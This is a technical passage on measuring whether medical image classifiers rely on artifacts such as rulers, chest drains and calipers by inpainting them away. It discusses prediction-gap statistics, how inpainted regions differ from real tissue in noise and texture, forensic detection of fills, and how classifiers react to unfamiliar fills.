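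The retrained classifier could also have learned to treat a fill as a sign of a benign lesion, because only benign training images contained fills. Replacing a patch with a fill would then swap one benign sign for another, and the gap would be close to zero. Nauta and colleagues raise this risk but found little evidence for it when they filled random areas. They add that a more sophisticated network might behave differently.

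Retraining can also shift a classifier's reliance to another artifact. *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) describes an earlier finding, the Whac-a-Mole effect, that suppressing one shortcut can strengthen another. It also notes that generative models now produce many of the edits used to weaken shortcuts, but that any set of edits covers only some of the shortcuts in real data. Nauta and colleagues removed only the patches from their training images and did not measure whether reliance on rulers grew.

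### Pacemakers, chest drains and rulers

To check whether larger gaps mean stronger reliance, Weng and colleagues varied how strongly the artifact correlated with disease in the training data. The artifact appeared in 100, 75 or 50 percent of diseased images, and at 50 percent it carried no information about the label. They trained ResNet-18 classifiers and edited the images with FastDiME.

In the balanced test sets, half the images originally had the artifact. Weng and colleagues removed it from those images and added it to the others. In the table, a negative gap for addition means that adding the artifact raised the output. The AUC column compares results on a test set as biased as the training data with results on the balanced one.

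| Artifact and predicted label | Diseased training images with artifact | AUC, biased → balanced test set | MAD, all edits | Signed gap, removal | Signed gap, addition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pacemaker, enlarged heart | 100% | 0.98 → 0.58 | 0.36 | 0.40 | −0.26 |
| | 75% | 0.80 → 0.71 | 0.15 | 0.14 | −0.03 |
| | 50% | 0.72 → 0.73 | 0.12 | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Chest drain, pneumothorax | 100% | 0.98 → 0.65 | 0.13 | 0.04 | −0.22 |
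| | 75% | 0.87 → 0.73 | 0.07 | 0.01 | −0.10 |
| | 50% | 0.70 → 0.71 | 0.03 | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Ruler, malignant lesion | 100% | 0.98 → 0.70 | 0.19 | 0.15 | −0.20 |
| | 75% | 0.86 → 0.82 | 0.10 | 0.01 | −0.09 |
| | 50% | 0.87 → 0.85 | 0.09 | −0.04 | −0.03 |

The gaps grow with the correlation in training for all three artifacts and by every measure. This is good evidence that the method measures reliance on the artifacts and not just the effect of editing the images.

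The most biased classifier relied heavily on chest drains. Its AUC fell from 0.98 to 0.65 when drains stopped predicting the disease, and adding a drain raised its output by 0.22. But removing drains lowered its output by only 0.04, so the removal test alone might have suggested that the classifier largely ignored them.

Removing the drains hardly changed the output in either direction, so the small average doesn't come from large changes that cancel. The MAD of 0.13 averages over equal numbers of removals and additions, and the additions alone must have a MAD of at least 0.22. The removals therefore have a MAD of at most about 0.05, even allowing for rounding. The most likely reason for these small changes is incomplete removal, since FastDiME seems to have left many drains partly visible. Some of the images may also never have had a drain, because Weng and colleagues had no drain labels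 for patients without the disease and used a network's predictions instead.

### Why the MAD doesn't fall to zero

The balanced ruler classifier had no reason to use rulers, but its MAD was still 0.09, almost the same as the 0.10 of the classifier trained at 75 percent. A floor like this appears whenever editing disturbs the output at random. Let d be the prediction gap for one image, and suppose the classifier ignores the artifact, so that d is only random change, normally distributed around zero with standard deviation s. Then

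E[d] = 0

E|d| = 2 ∫₀^∞ t · e^(−t²/2s²) / (s√(2π)) dt = s√(2/π) ≈ 0.8s

If removing artifacts changes predictions only at random, with mean zero and standard deviation s, the signed mean over n images has a standard error of s/√n and approaches zero as n grows. The MAD stays at about 0.8s however many images the tester uses. Random changes with a standard deviation of about 0.11 would therefore give a MAD of 0.09 even if the classifier did not rely on the artifacts.

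Subtracting the floor from the MAD doesn't recover a classifier's true reliance. If the true reliance is 0.10 on every image and editing adds random change with a standard deviation of 0.11, the signed mean is correctly 0.10, but the MAD is about 0.12. Subtracting the floor of 0.09 from the MAD leaves 0.03, less than a third of the true reliance, because random changes partly hide a moderate effect instead of adding to it. This may be why the MAD hardly separates the two less biased ruler classifiers.

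Random change doesn't explain everything in the balanced ruler classifier, however. With 254 ruler images and s = 0.11, the standard error is about 0.007, so a signed gap of −0.04 is more than five standard errors from zero. The addition gap is also negative, at −0.03, which means that the output rose whether FastDiME removed a ruler or added one. Reliance on rulers would have moved it in opposite directions. Let r be the amount by which a ruler raises the output and e the amount by which editing raises it, and assume both are the same in the two halves of the test set:

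removal: r − e = −0.04

addition: −r − e = −0.03

Solving these gives e = 0.035 and r = −0.005. On these assumptions, the classifier barely responded to rulers, and the editing itself raised its output by 3.5 points. For the most biased ruler classifier, the same calculation gives r = 0.175 and e = 0.025, so nearly all of its signed gap came from reliance on rulers. The calculation would be misleading for the chest drains, because adding a drain probably worked much better than removing one.

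The same reasoning applies to Nauta and colleagues' retrained classifier. After patch removal, the probability of the correct label fell in only 40.4 percent of the images, by 0.047 on average. Since the MAD was 0.044, the probability must have risen by about 0.042 on average in the rest. The signed mean is therefore less than 0.01, so the MAD alone might be mistaken for a small remnant of the shortcut. For the original classifier, the probability moved the same way in almost every image, so the signed mean and the MAD are nearly equal in size.

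### Calipers in ultrasound segmentation

In *Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Segmentation*, Lin, Weng and colleagues (2024) found that a segmentation network, which outlines an object instead of naming it, can also rely on calipers. They trained a network to outline 13 anatomical structures in 3,775 fetal ultrasound images, most of which had text and calipers from the original examination. They kept a tenth of the images for testing and made a copy of this test set with the marks inpainted away.

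The table gives the network's mean Dice score against a doctor's outlines. The standard deviation between images is in brackets.

| View | With text and calipers | Marks inpainted away | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head | 77.0 (5.1) | 70.9 (8.2) | −6.1 |
| Abdomen | 82.1 (6.6) | 78.9 (7.7) | −3.2 |
| Femur | 93.8 (1.8) | 91.8 (4.9) | −2.0 |
| Cervix | 76.3 (4.1) | 71.8 (4.9) | −4.5 |

Lin and colleagues argue that the marks help the network because certain marks always accompany certain organs. Without the marks, the network can fail to outline a clearly visible structure. This is a problem for live outlining during a scan, when the sonographer has not placed any calipers yet. For the femur, the mean fell by only two points but the standard deviation more than doubled, so the loss may come mainly from a few images on which the network did badly.

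Fill error is a particular concern here because sonographers place calipers on the edges of the structure they are measuring, and the network has to find those same edges. If the fill blurs a stretch of skull, the Dice score could fall even for a network that ignores calipers. Lin and colleagues did not inpaint similar marks elsewhere on the outline for comparison. But they found that the network's outlines also changed in recordings of a sonographer adding marks to a frozen image, where no inpainting was involved.

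### Dark corners and hair

A large prediction gap doesn't show that the classifier learned a shortcut. Pewton, Cassidy and colleagues (2023) trained a network on 5,512 skin images without dark corners and tested it on 4,124 images that all had them. Each set was half melanoma. Since the network never saw a dark corner in training, it could not have learned to associate them with melanoma. Pewton and colleagues then filled the corners with Telea's fast marching or the Navier–Stokes method. These are the results for Telea:

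| Dark corners | Images | Sensitivity, before → after | Specificity, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 1,818 | 86% → 86% | 32% → 30% |
| Medium | 976 | 91% → 88% | 24% → 30% |
| Large | 846 | 99% → 72% | 1% → 50% |
| All test images | 4,124 | 90% → 84% | 23% → 34% |

(The total includes 484 images that belong to none of the three size groups.)

With large dark corners, the network classified almost every image as melanoma. Pewton and colleagues point out that melanomas are often dark brown or black, so the network may have treated the corners as more dark lesion. A removal test can detect this kind of response but can't show whether it comes from a correlation learned in training. The difference may not matter much to a clinic, since the benign moles are misdiagnosed either way, but it affects how to fix the classifier, because balancing the training data would not help when that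 data has no dark corners.

The choice of fill also mattered. On the large-corner images, sensitivity was 81 percent and specificity 43 percent with Navier–Stokes, compared with 72 and 50 percent with Telea. The images and classifier were the same, so only the fills can explain the differences.

Filling the dark corners recovered little of the network's overall accuracy. Accuracy was 82 percent on clean validation images, 57 percent on the test images and 59 percent on the test images after either fill. It was only 59 percent even on test images with small dark corners, and filling those corners did not raise it. The 25-point drop from validation to test was probably due partly to other differences between the test and training images.

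Pewton and colleagues also tried adding realistic artificial corners to the training images. They conclude that the network learned to ignore dark corners, but their removal results cast doubt on this. On images with large corners, accuracy was 60 percent before filling and 59 or 60 percent after. But sensitivity rose from 39 percent to 49 percent with Telea and 60 percent with Navier–Stokes, while specificity fell from 80 percent to 70 and 58. Filling the corners still strongly affected the network's predictions, now in the opposite direction, but accuracy barely changed because the rise in sensitivity offset the fall in specificity.

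Most tests on hair have measured whether removing it from images improves a classifier, rather than whether the classifier relies on it. In *Integrated convolutional neural network for skin cancer classification*, Bansal and Sundaramurthy (2023) pasted hair from real photographs onto 5,000 skin images with little or no hair, then removed it with a black-hat filter and Telea's method. Networks trained on the cleaned images were 1.8 to 2.3 percent more accurate than the same kinds of network trained on the hairy ones. This suggests that hair hides useful detail, but it doesn't show how much any one classifier relies on hair, because the compared classifiers were trained on different images. With the same images, Bansal and Sundaramurthy could have measured reliance and fill error separately by running one fixed classifier on the original, hairy and cleaned versions of each picture.

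## How filled regions differ from real skin and tissue

A filled region can match the colour of the surrounding skin but still differ from it in the finest detail. A camera adds a little random noise to every pixel, and most inpainting methods leave out some or all of it. Interpolation across a single hair is the simplest example.

### What happens to noise under a hair

Take a hair five pixels wide on evenly coloured skin, and let A and B be the clean pixels on either side of it. Suppose the noise in A and B is independent and has variance v. Linear interpolation gives the k-th filled pixel the value

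I(k) = [(6 − k)A + kB] / 6

and the noise in that value has variance

[(6 − k)² + k²] v / 36

For the five pixels this comes to 0.72v, 0.56v, 0.50v, 0.56v and 0.72v, an average of 0.61v. Averaging two noisy pixels cancels part of their noise, and it cancels the most in the middle of the hair, where A and B have equal weight.

That loss is modest, but there is a larger change: the brightness values of the five filled pixels now lie on a straight line between A and B. The second difference, I(k−1) − 2I(k) + I(k+1), measures how sharply the brightness bends at pixel k. In real noise, its variance is v + 4v + v = 6v. A straight line doesn't bend, so the second difference is zero at all five filled pixels, apart from rounding.

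The second difference emphasizes rapid variation. It multiplies the height of a wave with frequency f, in cycles per pixel, by 4 sin²(πf). A wave 20 pixels long shrinks to a tenth of its height, while the fastest possible pattern, alternating bright and dark pixels, grows fourfold. If the second difference is zero throughout the fill, then the fill lacks high frequencies.

The fill lacks random differences between neighbouring pixels only in the direction across the hair. Each row is filled from its own border pixels, which have their own noise, so neighbouring rows still differ at random. This leaves faint streaks across the gap.

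### Measuring the difference

Several measurements from photo forensics, the study of forged and altered images, also work on fills. Applied to the hair, they give these values:

| Measurement | Real noise | Interpolated hair |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of one pixel over many photographs | v | 0.61v on average |
| Variance among the five pixels of one photograph | v | 0.14v |
| Variance of the second difference | 6v | 0 |
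| Variance of the noise residual | 0.67v | 0 |
| Variance of the step from a border pixel to the first filled pixel | 2v | 0.06v |

The noise residual is the image minus a denoised copy of itself. Denoising keeps most of the picture, so the subtraction leaves mostly noise. The table uses a simple denoiser that replaces each pixel with the mean of itself and its two neighbours. The residual is then the second difference divided by −3, so it is also zero in the fill.

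A radial power spectrum measures how much an image patch varies at each scale, from coarse to fine. A Fourier transform splits the patch into waves, and the spectrum gives the average squared amplitude of the waves at each frequency, whatever their direction. The patch must be fairly wide for this to work, so the method suits the fill that replaces a ruler or sticker better than the fill that replaces a hair.

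Local variance is the variance inside a small window that moves across the image. One older forensic test measures the local variance of the Laplacian, the two-dimensional counterpart of the second difference. Harmonic inpainting sets the Laplacian to zero throughout the hole, so its local variance there is zero. Texture statistics also describe how the variation is arranged. For example, a grey-level co-occurrence matrix counts how often a pixel of one brightness sits next to a pixel of another, which separates fine grain from broad stripes even when their variances are equal.

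Patch copying does well on most of these measurements because the copied pixels contain real noise. But the same noise then appears twice in the image, and some forensic methods search for such duplicates.

To measure colour drift, one can compare the mean colour of the fill with that of a thin ring just outside the mask. Real skin also varies in colour, so a small difference is weak evidence of drift. Filling a spot that had no artifact and comparing the fill with the pixels it replaced is more informative.

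Seams can be detected by comparing the changes in brightness across the mask's edge with those between neighbouring pixels elsewhere. Changes that are too large make a visible line, but those at the borders of the interpolated hair regions are much too small. *A Biophysically-Conditioned Generative Framework for 3D Brain Tumor MRI Synthesis* (2025) reports subtle texture mismatches and imperfect transitions near the edges of some of its fills in brain scans.

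### Skin, ultrasound and X-ray

In a skin photograph, camera noise is the finest detail. Pores, skin lines and pigment network are coarser, and a smooth fill removes all of this detail. A few missing pores probably matter little for a diagnosis, but a gap in the pigment network can change it.

The size at which the tester fills the image also matters. Many classifiers take images 224 pixels wide. Shrinking a photograph from 1,024 pixels wide to that width by averaging merges about 21 pixels into one, which cuts the variance of independent noise to about 1/21 in both real skin and fill. If the tester fills the photograph before shrinking it, most of the difference in noise disappears before the image reaches the classifier, but a gap in the pigment network is large enough to remain.

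Ultrasound is harder to imitate because its grain, called speckle, comes from the tissue itself. Echoes from many tiny structures interfere with one another, producing grains that each cover several pixels. Repeating the scan under the same conditions produces the same pattern. Independent noise in each pixel therefore looks wrong even at the right strength. Mikolaj and colleagues' noise fill had the wrong pattern because they drew each pixel independently. Its strength was probably wrong too, because they cut the noise's standard deviation to a tenth to make it less conspicuous.

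Learned fills tend to lose speckle as well. *Mask2Restore* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses this deliberately to clean ultrasound images. It trains a network to predict hidden blocks of 7 × 7 pixels from their surroundings, with squared error as the loss. The surroundings don't determine the exact speckle inside a block, so the network predicts something close to the average. Running a whole image through the trained network then removes much of the speckle. On simulated scans with known speckle-free versions, the output had an SSIM of 0.810. An older method that hides single pixels scored 0.303, because a single pixel's speckle can be predicted from its neighbours. The larger blocks don't explain the whole improvement, since *Mask2Restore* also trains for agreement between several image sizes. By the same reasoning, a learned fill could continue the speckle across a caliper line one pixel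 wide, but not across a block of text.

*Improved cystic hygroma detection from prenatal imaging using ultrasound-specific self-supervised representation learning* (2025) removes calipers and text with Navier–Stokes inpainting, a classical method, and states that this "maintains the local ultrasound texture statistics". That is doubtful except for very thin marks, because the method continues edges but not texture.

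Another way to hide the mismatch is to remove the grain everywhere. *Combining Bayesian and Deep Learning Methods for the Delineation of the Fan* (2021) fills ultrasound annotations with Telea's method, then denoises the whole image by averaging pixels whose surroundings look alike. Denoising makes the fill blend in better, but it also changes every other pixel. In a removal test, the tester would have to denoise the original the same way before comparing predictions.

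X-ray grain comes mainly from the random arrival of photons, so its strength depends on how much radiation passed through the body at each point. Where a chest drain crosses from lung to heart, a realistic fill needs different levels of grain over the lung and the heart.

### Noise as evidence of inpainting

Before diffusion models became common, forensic researchers used the mismatch in noise to find inpainted regions. *Noise Doesn't Lie* (Li, Ke and colleagues, 2021) reports that the noise residual looks different inside and outside the areas filled by three 2017–2019 inpainting networks. It describes a detector built to take both the image and its residual as input.

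Their training data isolates the role of pixel statistics. They passed real photographs through an autoencoder, cut random shapes out of the reconstructions and pasted them back onto the originals. The pasted regions depict the same things as the pixels they replace, so a network can find them only through small differences in properties such as noise, blur or colour. Adding these images to the training set helped the detector find fills by inpainters it had not been trained on. In photographs of places, a detector trained on the output of only one inpainter reached a mean IoU of 77.6 percent on fills by the newest of the three inpainters, and adding the pasted reconstructions raised this to 82.0 percent. On faces, the figure rose from 81.2 to 88.0 percent.

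This approach relies on a contrast between a synthetic region and its untouched surroundings. Latent diffusion removes much of that contrast by passing the whole image through an autoencoder. In *DiffusionPrint*, Giakoumoglou and Papadopoulos (2026) compared power spectra between 0.2 and 0.5 cycles per pixel, or patterns that repeat every two to five pixels. For all three generators they tested, the autoencoder's reconstruction weakened the high frequencies of real patches and moved their spectrum towards that of generated patches.

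They then trained a network to ignore this shared change and respond only to the remaining differences between generated and real content, by teaching it to represent a real patch and its reconstruction similarly. A simple classifier using these representations distinguished generated from real patches with 88 percent accuracy, compared with 50 percent for guessing, although 22 of the 25 generators in the test were new to the network. The same architecture with ordinary training reached 75 percent.

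The new signal also helped to locate fills when Giakoumoglou and Papadopoulos used it to replace a signal based on camera noise in an existing system called TruFor. The F1 score, which penalises both missed and falsely marked pixels, rose from 46 to 74 percent for one version of the Flux generator on mask shapes that were absent from the system's final training, but only from 23 to 25 percent for Stable Diffusion 2.1. Fills therefore carry distinct traces even after the autoencoder has altered everything around them, but these traces are much easier to find for some generators than for others.

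### Changes across the whole image

Most detectors of AI-generated images seem to rely little on the filled region. In *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts*, Nebioglu, Bilgiç and Popescu (2026) tested this on 30,000 everyday photographs that three latent diffusion models had inpainted. Their method, Inpainting Exchange (INP-X), restores the original pixels everywhere outside the mask. The same step removes the effect of the autoencoder round trip from a removal test.

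Because the generated pixels stay the same, a detector that recognises generated content should do about as well after the exchange as before. Instead, accuracy on an even mix of real and edited images fell from 94 to 55 percent for the detector Corvi2023, and from 98 to 58 percent for DDA, which its developers designed to avoid such biases. Two commercial services fell from above 90 to about 55 percent. The best detector, B-Free, fell from 97 to 81 percent.

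To find the cause, Nebioglu and colleagues changed one ingredient at a time and recorded how often Corvi2023 called the result fake:

| Image | Called fake |
|---|---|
| Real photograph | 1% |
| Real photograph after the autoencoder round trip, with nothing generated | 91% |
| Standard inpainting | 89% |
| Standard inpainting with the original pixels restored inside the mask | 88% |
| Standard inpainting with the original pixels restored outside the mask | 11% |
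| RePaint, which works without an autoencoder | 10% |

The round trip alone triggers the detector, and the generated content adds almost nothing. Seams can't explain the result either, because the images in both the fourth and fifth rows have seams, and accuracy stayed between 53 and 62 percent across seven ways of blending or moving the edge.

Encoding and decoding the image accounted for 97.3 percent of the change in the spectrum outside the mask. Nebioglu and colleagues attribute this to the same averaging that removes speckle. The compressed image cannot store random noise, so a decoder trained mainly to minimise squared error reconstructs the average of all images that compress to the same numbers. In practice, decoders are also trained with losses that favour realistic detail, but they still lose high frequencies. A simple classifier using only the background's power spectrum separated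 real from inpainted photographs with an AUC of 0.94, compared with 0.61 using colour statistics and 0.66 using co-occurrence texture.

The next table gives the mean squared difference between the spectra of real and edited images, multiplied by 1,000, before and after the exchange.

| Photographs | Standard inpainting | Original pixels restored outside the mask |
|---|---|---|
| Faces | 15.31 | 12.87 |
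| Street scenes | 11.47 | 5.89 |
| Everyday objects and scenes | 17.13 | 1.92 |
| Indoor scenes | 23.42 | 1.94 |

Restoring the original pixels outside the mask removes about nine tenths of the difference in the last two sets but only a sixth of it in faces. Nebioglu and colleagues suggest that faces have less damage outside the mask to undo because the autoencoder reconstructs them better than cluttered scenes. Only the masked pixels still differ afterward, so most of the difference in the face images must come from the fill. Close-up skin has more in common with a face than with an indoor scene, so skin images may not behave like the indoor scenes.

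Newer generators cause the same problem to a lesser degree. The remaining error outside the mask was 2.41 for Stable Diffusion 1.4, 2.18 for its successor SDXL and 1.63 for Flux, whose autoencoder keeps more information. Corvi2023's accuracy fell along with the error, from 95 percent for Stable Diffusion 1.4 to 92 percent for SDXL and 88 percent for Flux.

Restoring the surroundings of a filled region doesn't remove the traces inside it. When Nebioglu and colleagues gave the detector Corvi2023 only the masked region, its accuracy was 75 percent both before and after the surroundings were restored. A detector based on the image-and-text model CLIP reached 87 percent. A network they trained on crops of the filled regions recognised them 89 percent of the time.

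The exchange also restores the difference in camera noise between the fill and its surroundings. Every sensor has a fixed pattern of slightly more and less sensitive pixels. Latent inpainting destroys this pattern across the whole image, and the exchange restores it outside the mask. Nebioglu and colleagues expect forensic methods based on the pattern to fail after the exchange, because the background is intact. Giakoumoglou and Papadopoulos think existing methods for locating edits can still be used on such images. Their view is more plausible for methods that look for a region where the pattern is missing, since the fill lacks the pattern and its surroundings have it.

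Adding noise to the fill is probably only a partial remedy. Nebioglu and colleagues denoised whole inpainted images and then added artificial sensor noise with realistic statistics. This lowered Corvi2023's accuracy only to 83 percent, whereas the exchange lowered it to 55 percent. They attribute the difference to the fixed sensor pattern and the block pattern of JPEG compression, which random noise can't reproduce.

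### Why the usual quality scores hide this

Most studies judge a fill by comparing whole images, and in a removal test most of the image hasn't changed. If a fill covers a share p of the picture and has a similarity of S inside the mask, the whole-image similarity is about

1 − p(1 − S)

If 5 percent of the image is filled and the filled region has a similarity of 0.6, the average similarity over the whole image is 1 − 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.98. PSNR is inflated in the same way. Averaging the squared error over the whole image divides it by 20, which adds 13 dB, so a mediocre 27 dB inside the mask becomes 40 dB, which looks excellent.

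Nauta and colleagues used whole-image SSIM as one of two checks on their inpainter. When they filled random ovals in images without patches, the mean SSIM was 0.970, which they took as a sign that the filled images closely resembled the originals. But this score averages over the whole image, so if nothing outside the ovals changed, similarity inside them would be only 0.40 if they covered 5 percent of the image, or 0.70 if they covered 10 percent. For images from which they had removed a real patch, the mean was 0.899. This is an even weaker measure of the fill's quality, because it compares the filled image with one that still has the patch, so even a perfect removal would lower the score.

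Inpainting Exchange shows that SSIM and FID can change even when the fill does not. On faces, restoring the original surroundings raised SSIM from 0.78 to 0.91 and improved FID from 46.7 to 38.6. FID is also weak here because its standard version resizes every image to 299 × 299 pixels before comparing features, which removes much of the fine noise from larger photographs.

Even when the scores are computed only inside the mask, smooth fills still score better than realistic ones. Suppose the true skin under a ruler has an even colour plus noise of variance v. A perfectly smooth fill of the right colour has a mean squared error of v. A fill with independent noise of the same variance looks just like real skin, but its own noise raises the error to 2v, which lowers its PSNR by 3 dB.

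SSIM ranks the two fills the same way. For two patches with the same mean brightness, it is

(2c + C) / (v₁ + v₂ + C)

where v₁ and v₂ are their variances, c is their covariance and C is a constant, about 58.5 for brightness levels from 0 to 255. Let the noise have a variance of 25, which is a standard deviation of five levels. The covariance is about zero for both fills. The smooth one scores 58.5 / 83.5 = 0.70 and the realistic one 58.5 / 108.5 = 0.54.

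### Scoring only the filled pixels

The inpainting task of the Brain Tumor Segmentation challenge (BraTS) is a medical benchmark that scores only the filled region. Kofler, Steinbauer and colleagues (2023), in *The Brain Tumor Segmentation (BraTS) Challenge*, asked teams to replace tumours in MRI scans with healthy tissue, so that software designed for healthy brains could process the scans. Because nobody knows what the tissue under a tumour would have looked like, the organisers rotated and mirrored the shapes of real tumours and placed them over healthy parts of the same brains, where the true pixels are known. They compute SSIM at every voxel (a pixel in three dimensions) but average it only over the healthy part of the mask. The ranking also uses PSNR and root mean squared error.

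The 2023 winner had a median SSIM of 0.91 and a PSNR of 23.6 dB, but its fills were blurry. The second-placed team used a diffusion model that worked slice by slice, and it scored only 0.86 and 20.4 dB. Its fills looked better within each slice but had stripes when viewed from other directions. Kofler and colleagues concluded that researchers need scores closer to expert judgment.

Scores have since risen, but the filled regions are still blurry. Zhang, Weng and Chen (2025), in *Robust 3D Brain MRI Inpainting with Random Masking Augmentation*, reached a mean SSIM of 0.919 and a PSNR of 26.9 dB on the 2025 test set and tied for first place. Kömürcü and Öksüz (2026), in *Sharpening the Ensemble*, note that both winning teams discuss blur and attribute it to their pixel-error losses.

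Kömürcü and Öksüz then averaged the two winners' fills pixel by pixel. This improved every score, but the fills stayed blurry. Next they sharpened the result with a standard filter, which can only amplify fine detail that is already there, including detail that is wrong. SSIM inside the mask fell from 0.8767 to 0.8765 at the best setting and further at the others, and the squared error rose. A small network trained to correct the averaged fills raised SSIM to 0.8780.

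Danese, Lombardi and Di Noia (2026), in *Now You Have My Healthy Attention*, measured how much fine texture their fills lacked. They isolated the fine detail by subtracting a slightly blurred copy of the image, made with a Gaussian one voxel wide. They then divided the root mean square of that detail over the scored region by the same quantity for the real tissue. The ratio averaged 0.65, with a standard deviation of 0.11. The ratio of powers is the square of this, so more than half of the high-frequency power was missing, even though part of the training loss penalised lost detail. The fills still had a mean SSIM of 0.864.

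The same ratio would work for skin, ultrasound and X-ray fills. A tester can fill artifact-free areas using masks shaped like the real artifact, then divide the amount of fine detail in the fill by the amount in the original pixels. A ratio well below 1 means the fill is too smooth. A realistic fill needs a ratio near 1, but plain random noise of the right strength would also have one, despite containing no pores or speckle. Comparing power spectra or co-occurrence counts inside the mask would detect such noise.

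## Whether classifiers respond to the fill itself

A fill can change a prediction even if the classifier ignores the artifact. The new pixels may look unlike anything in the training images. The outline of the mask may still be visible, and the classifier may respond to its shape. If the training images contained fills, the classifier may also have learned to associate them with one class. More realistic pixels largely solve the first problem and reduce the second, but they don't reliably solve the third.

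### Unfamiliar pixels

The effect is easiest to see with a crude fill. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) blacked out squares of 16 × 16 pixels in ImageNet photographs and recorded the predictions of a ResNet-50. The network classified a photograph of a flatworm as a crossword puzzle, a jigsaw puzzle or a cliff dwelling, depending on which squares were black. When they blacked out a random half of each of 10,000 photographs, the predictions were concentrated in a few classes such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. Jain and colleagues call this missingness bias. A convolutional network needs a value for every pixel, so it responds to the values that replace the missing ones.

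Losing the object can't be the main reason for these errors, because predictions also changed quickly when Jain and colleagues blacked out the least salient squares first. Once a quarter of the image was black, most new predictions had little to do with the original one. Filling the squares with the average colour of the dataset, a random colour or random noise had much the same effect as black. Blurring them reduced the bias, but a blurred square still shows some of its original content. VGG-16, the architecture Nauta and colleagues used to study coloured patches, had the same problem.

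Vision transformers were much steadier than the ResNet. A vision transformer cuts the image into squares, turns each square into a list of numbers called a token, and combines the tokens using attention. It can process any number of tokens, so a tester can delete the tokens for an unwanted region. A small transformer called ViT-S mostly kept its original prediction even when the tokens for large parts of the image were deleted. When the prediction did change, the new class was usually related to the old one. The architecture itself accounts for much of this, since ViT-S was also far steadier than the ResNet when both received images with regions blacked out.

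Jain and colleagues ran the experiment closest to a removal test. They removed the people from 21,634 everyday photographs and checked whether the predictions for other objects stayed the same. They removed people by deleting tokens for the transformer and blacking out pixels for the ResNet, and the ResNet's predictions changed more.

Deleting tokens needs no fill, but it requires access to the model's internals, which rules out most commercial classifiers. It also removes whole squares of the image, and an image 224 pixels wide has 14 × 14 = 196 of them. A straight hair two pixels wide running from one side to the other covers less than 1 percent of the image but touches at least 14 squares, or 7 percent. Deleting every square touched by ten such hairs could remove most of the lesion. The method would be better suited to a ruler along the edge of the picture.

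Another remedy is to retrain the classifier on images with missing squares. This made the ResNet much steadier, but retraining produces a different classifier, so findings about it may not hold for the original.

Classifiers should respond less to realistic fills than to black squares. In *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*, Agarwal and Nguyen (2019) compared four ways of replacing the bird in each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs. The Inception-v3 network classified 92.3 percent of the original photographs correctly.

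| What replaced the bird | Still classified correctly | Similarity to the original (MS-SSIM) |
|---|---|---|
| A blurred copy of the bird | 26.4% | 0.941 |
| Plain grey | 13.3% | 0.731 |
| Inpainted background | 8.9% | 0.707 |
| Random noise | 4.4% | 0.692 |

Agarwal and Nguyen conclude that inpainting removes the bird more effectively than blurring or greying it out, both of which leave its shape visible. (They also write that blurred and grey versions are three times as recognisable as inpainted ones, which is right for blur, but the ratio for grey is 1.5.) However, noise gave the lowest accuracy, even though it also leaves the outline visible. Noise looks nothing like a photograph, and low accuracy can mean either that the bird has been removed or that the strange pixels have disrupted the network. This experiment doesn't distinguish between the two.

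In one example, a network responded to the fill itself. It gave a photograph of a freight car a probability of 0.832 for the correct class. Greying out parts of the background while leaving the car in view lowered the probability to 0.003. Inpainting the same parts lowered it less.

Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, provide a way to put a number on unfamiliarity. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes, and used an explanation method to rank the pixels of each image by importance. They then replaced some of the pixels and measured accuracy twice, once with the original network and once with a new network trained on images with the same replacements. The original network scored 84.5 percent on unedited images. These are the results for replacing a tenth of the pixels:

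| Fill | Most important pixels: original → retrained network | Least important pixels: original → retrained network |
|---|---|---|
| Average colour | 44.1% → 74.9% | 74.3% → 80.9% |
| Noisy linear imputation | 67.7% → 69.7% | 82.2% → 81.4% |
| GAN | 74.5% → 74.8% | 80.8% → 81.1% |

If a network becomes much more accurate after retraining on filled images, the fill was unfamiliar to it before. In Rong and colleagues' experiment, retraining raised accuracy by 31 points when removed pixels were filled with the average colour, but by only 0.3 points when a GAN filled them. This suggests that a small, realistic fill causes little disruption, which is encouraging for removal tests. However, the GAN may have rebuilt some of what was removed, which would keep accuracy high with or without retraining. The replaced pixels were also scattered over very small images, so the GAN usually had real pixels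 close by, whereas the middle of a filled ruler has none.

Errors caused by realistic fills, like those caused by black squares, don't necessarily cancel when averaged over many images. The ResNet's predictions drifted towards classes that resemble black squares. A melanoma classifier's predictions can drift only towards malignant or benign, and if most fills push them the same way, the drift remains in the mean signed gap. This seems to have happened with the balanced ruler classifier of Weng and colleagues, since its output rose by about 3.5 points whether they removed a ruler or added one.

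Classifiers also differ in how strongly they respond to the same fill. If a ResNet has a larger prediction gap than a transformer, it may rely more on rulers, or it may respond more strongly to the fill.

Repeating a test with another fill can expose conclusions that depend on the fill. LIME is an explanation method that switches regions of an image on and off to find the important ones. Jain and colleagues ran it with eight different colours for the regions that were off. For the ResNet, the regions LIME picked with different colours agreed little more than random choices would.

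### The shape of the mask

In the table above, accuracy after retraining was 74.9 percent with the average colour and 69.7 percent with noisy linear imputation, although both methods replaced the same kind of pixels. With the average colour, accuracy was 74.9 percent whether a tenth or half of the pixels were replaced.

The extra information came from the masks. Rong and colleagues trained a network on the masks alone, which are black-and-white images showing only which pixels an explanation method selected. With masks from one method, the network's accuracy reached almost 80 percent. The selected pixels depend on what is in the picture, so their arrangement can reveal the class.

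They describe the leak using mutual information, written I(A; B), which measures in bits how much knowing A reduces the uncertainty about B. Let C be the class, M the mask and x′ the filled image. Then

I(x′; C) = I(x′; C | M) + I(M; C) − I(M; C | x′)

The left side is all the information the filled image gives about the class. On the right, I(x′; C | M) is what the image adds once the mask is known, I(M; C) is what the mask reveals by itself, and I(M; C | x′) is what the mask would still add once the filled image is known. If the mask is plainly visible in the image, the last term is zero and all the mask's information about the class leaks. If the fill hides the mask well, the last two terms roughly cancel.

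Suppose a classifier must decide whether an object is on the left or the right of a picture. Both sides are equally common, so the class carries one bit. The mask covers the object exactly, and the background doesn't indicate the side. With a grey fill, the equation gives 0 + 1 − 0 = 1 bit, and a retrained network can get every image right by finding the grey area. With a perfect fill, it gives 0 + 1 − 1 = 0 bits, and the network has to guess.

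Noisy linear imputation is designed to make the mask harder to see without the cost of training a generator. It sets each missing pixel to a weighted average of its eight neighbours:

new value = D/6 + G/12

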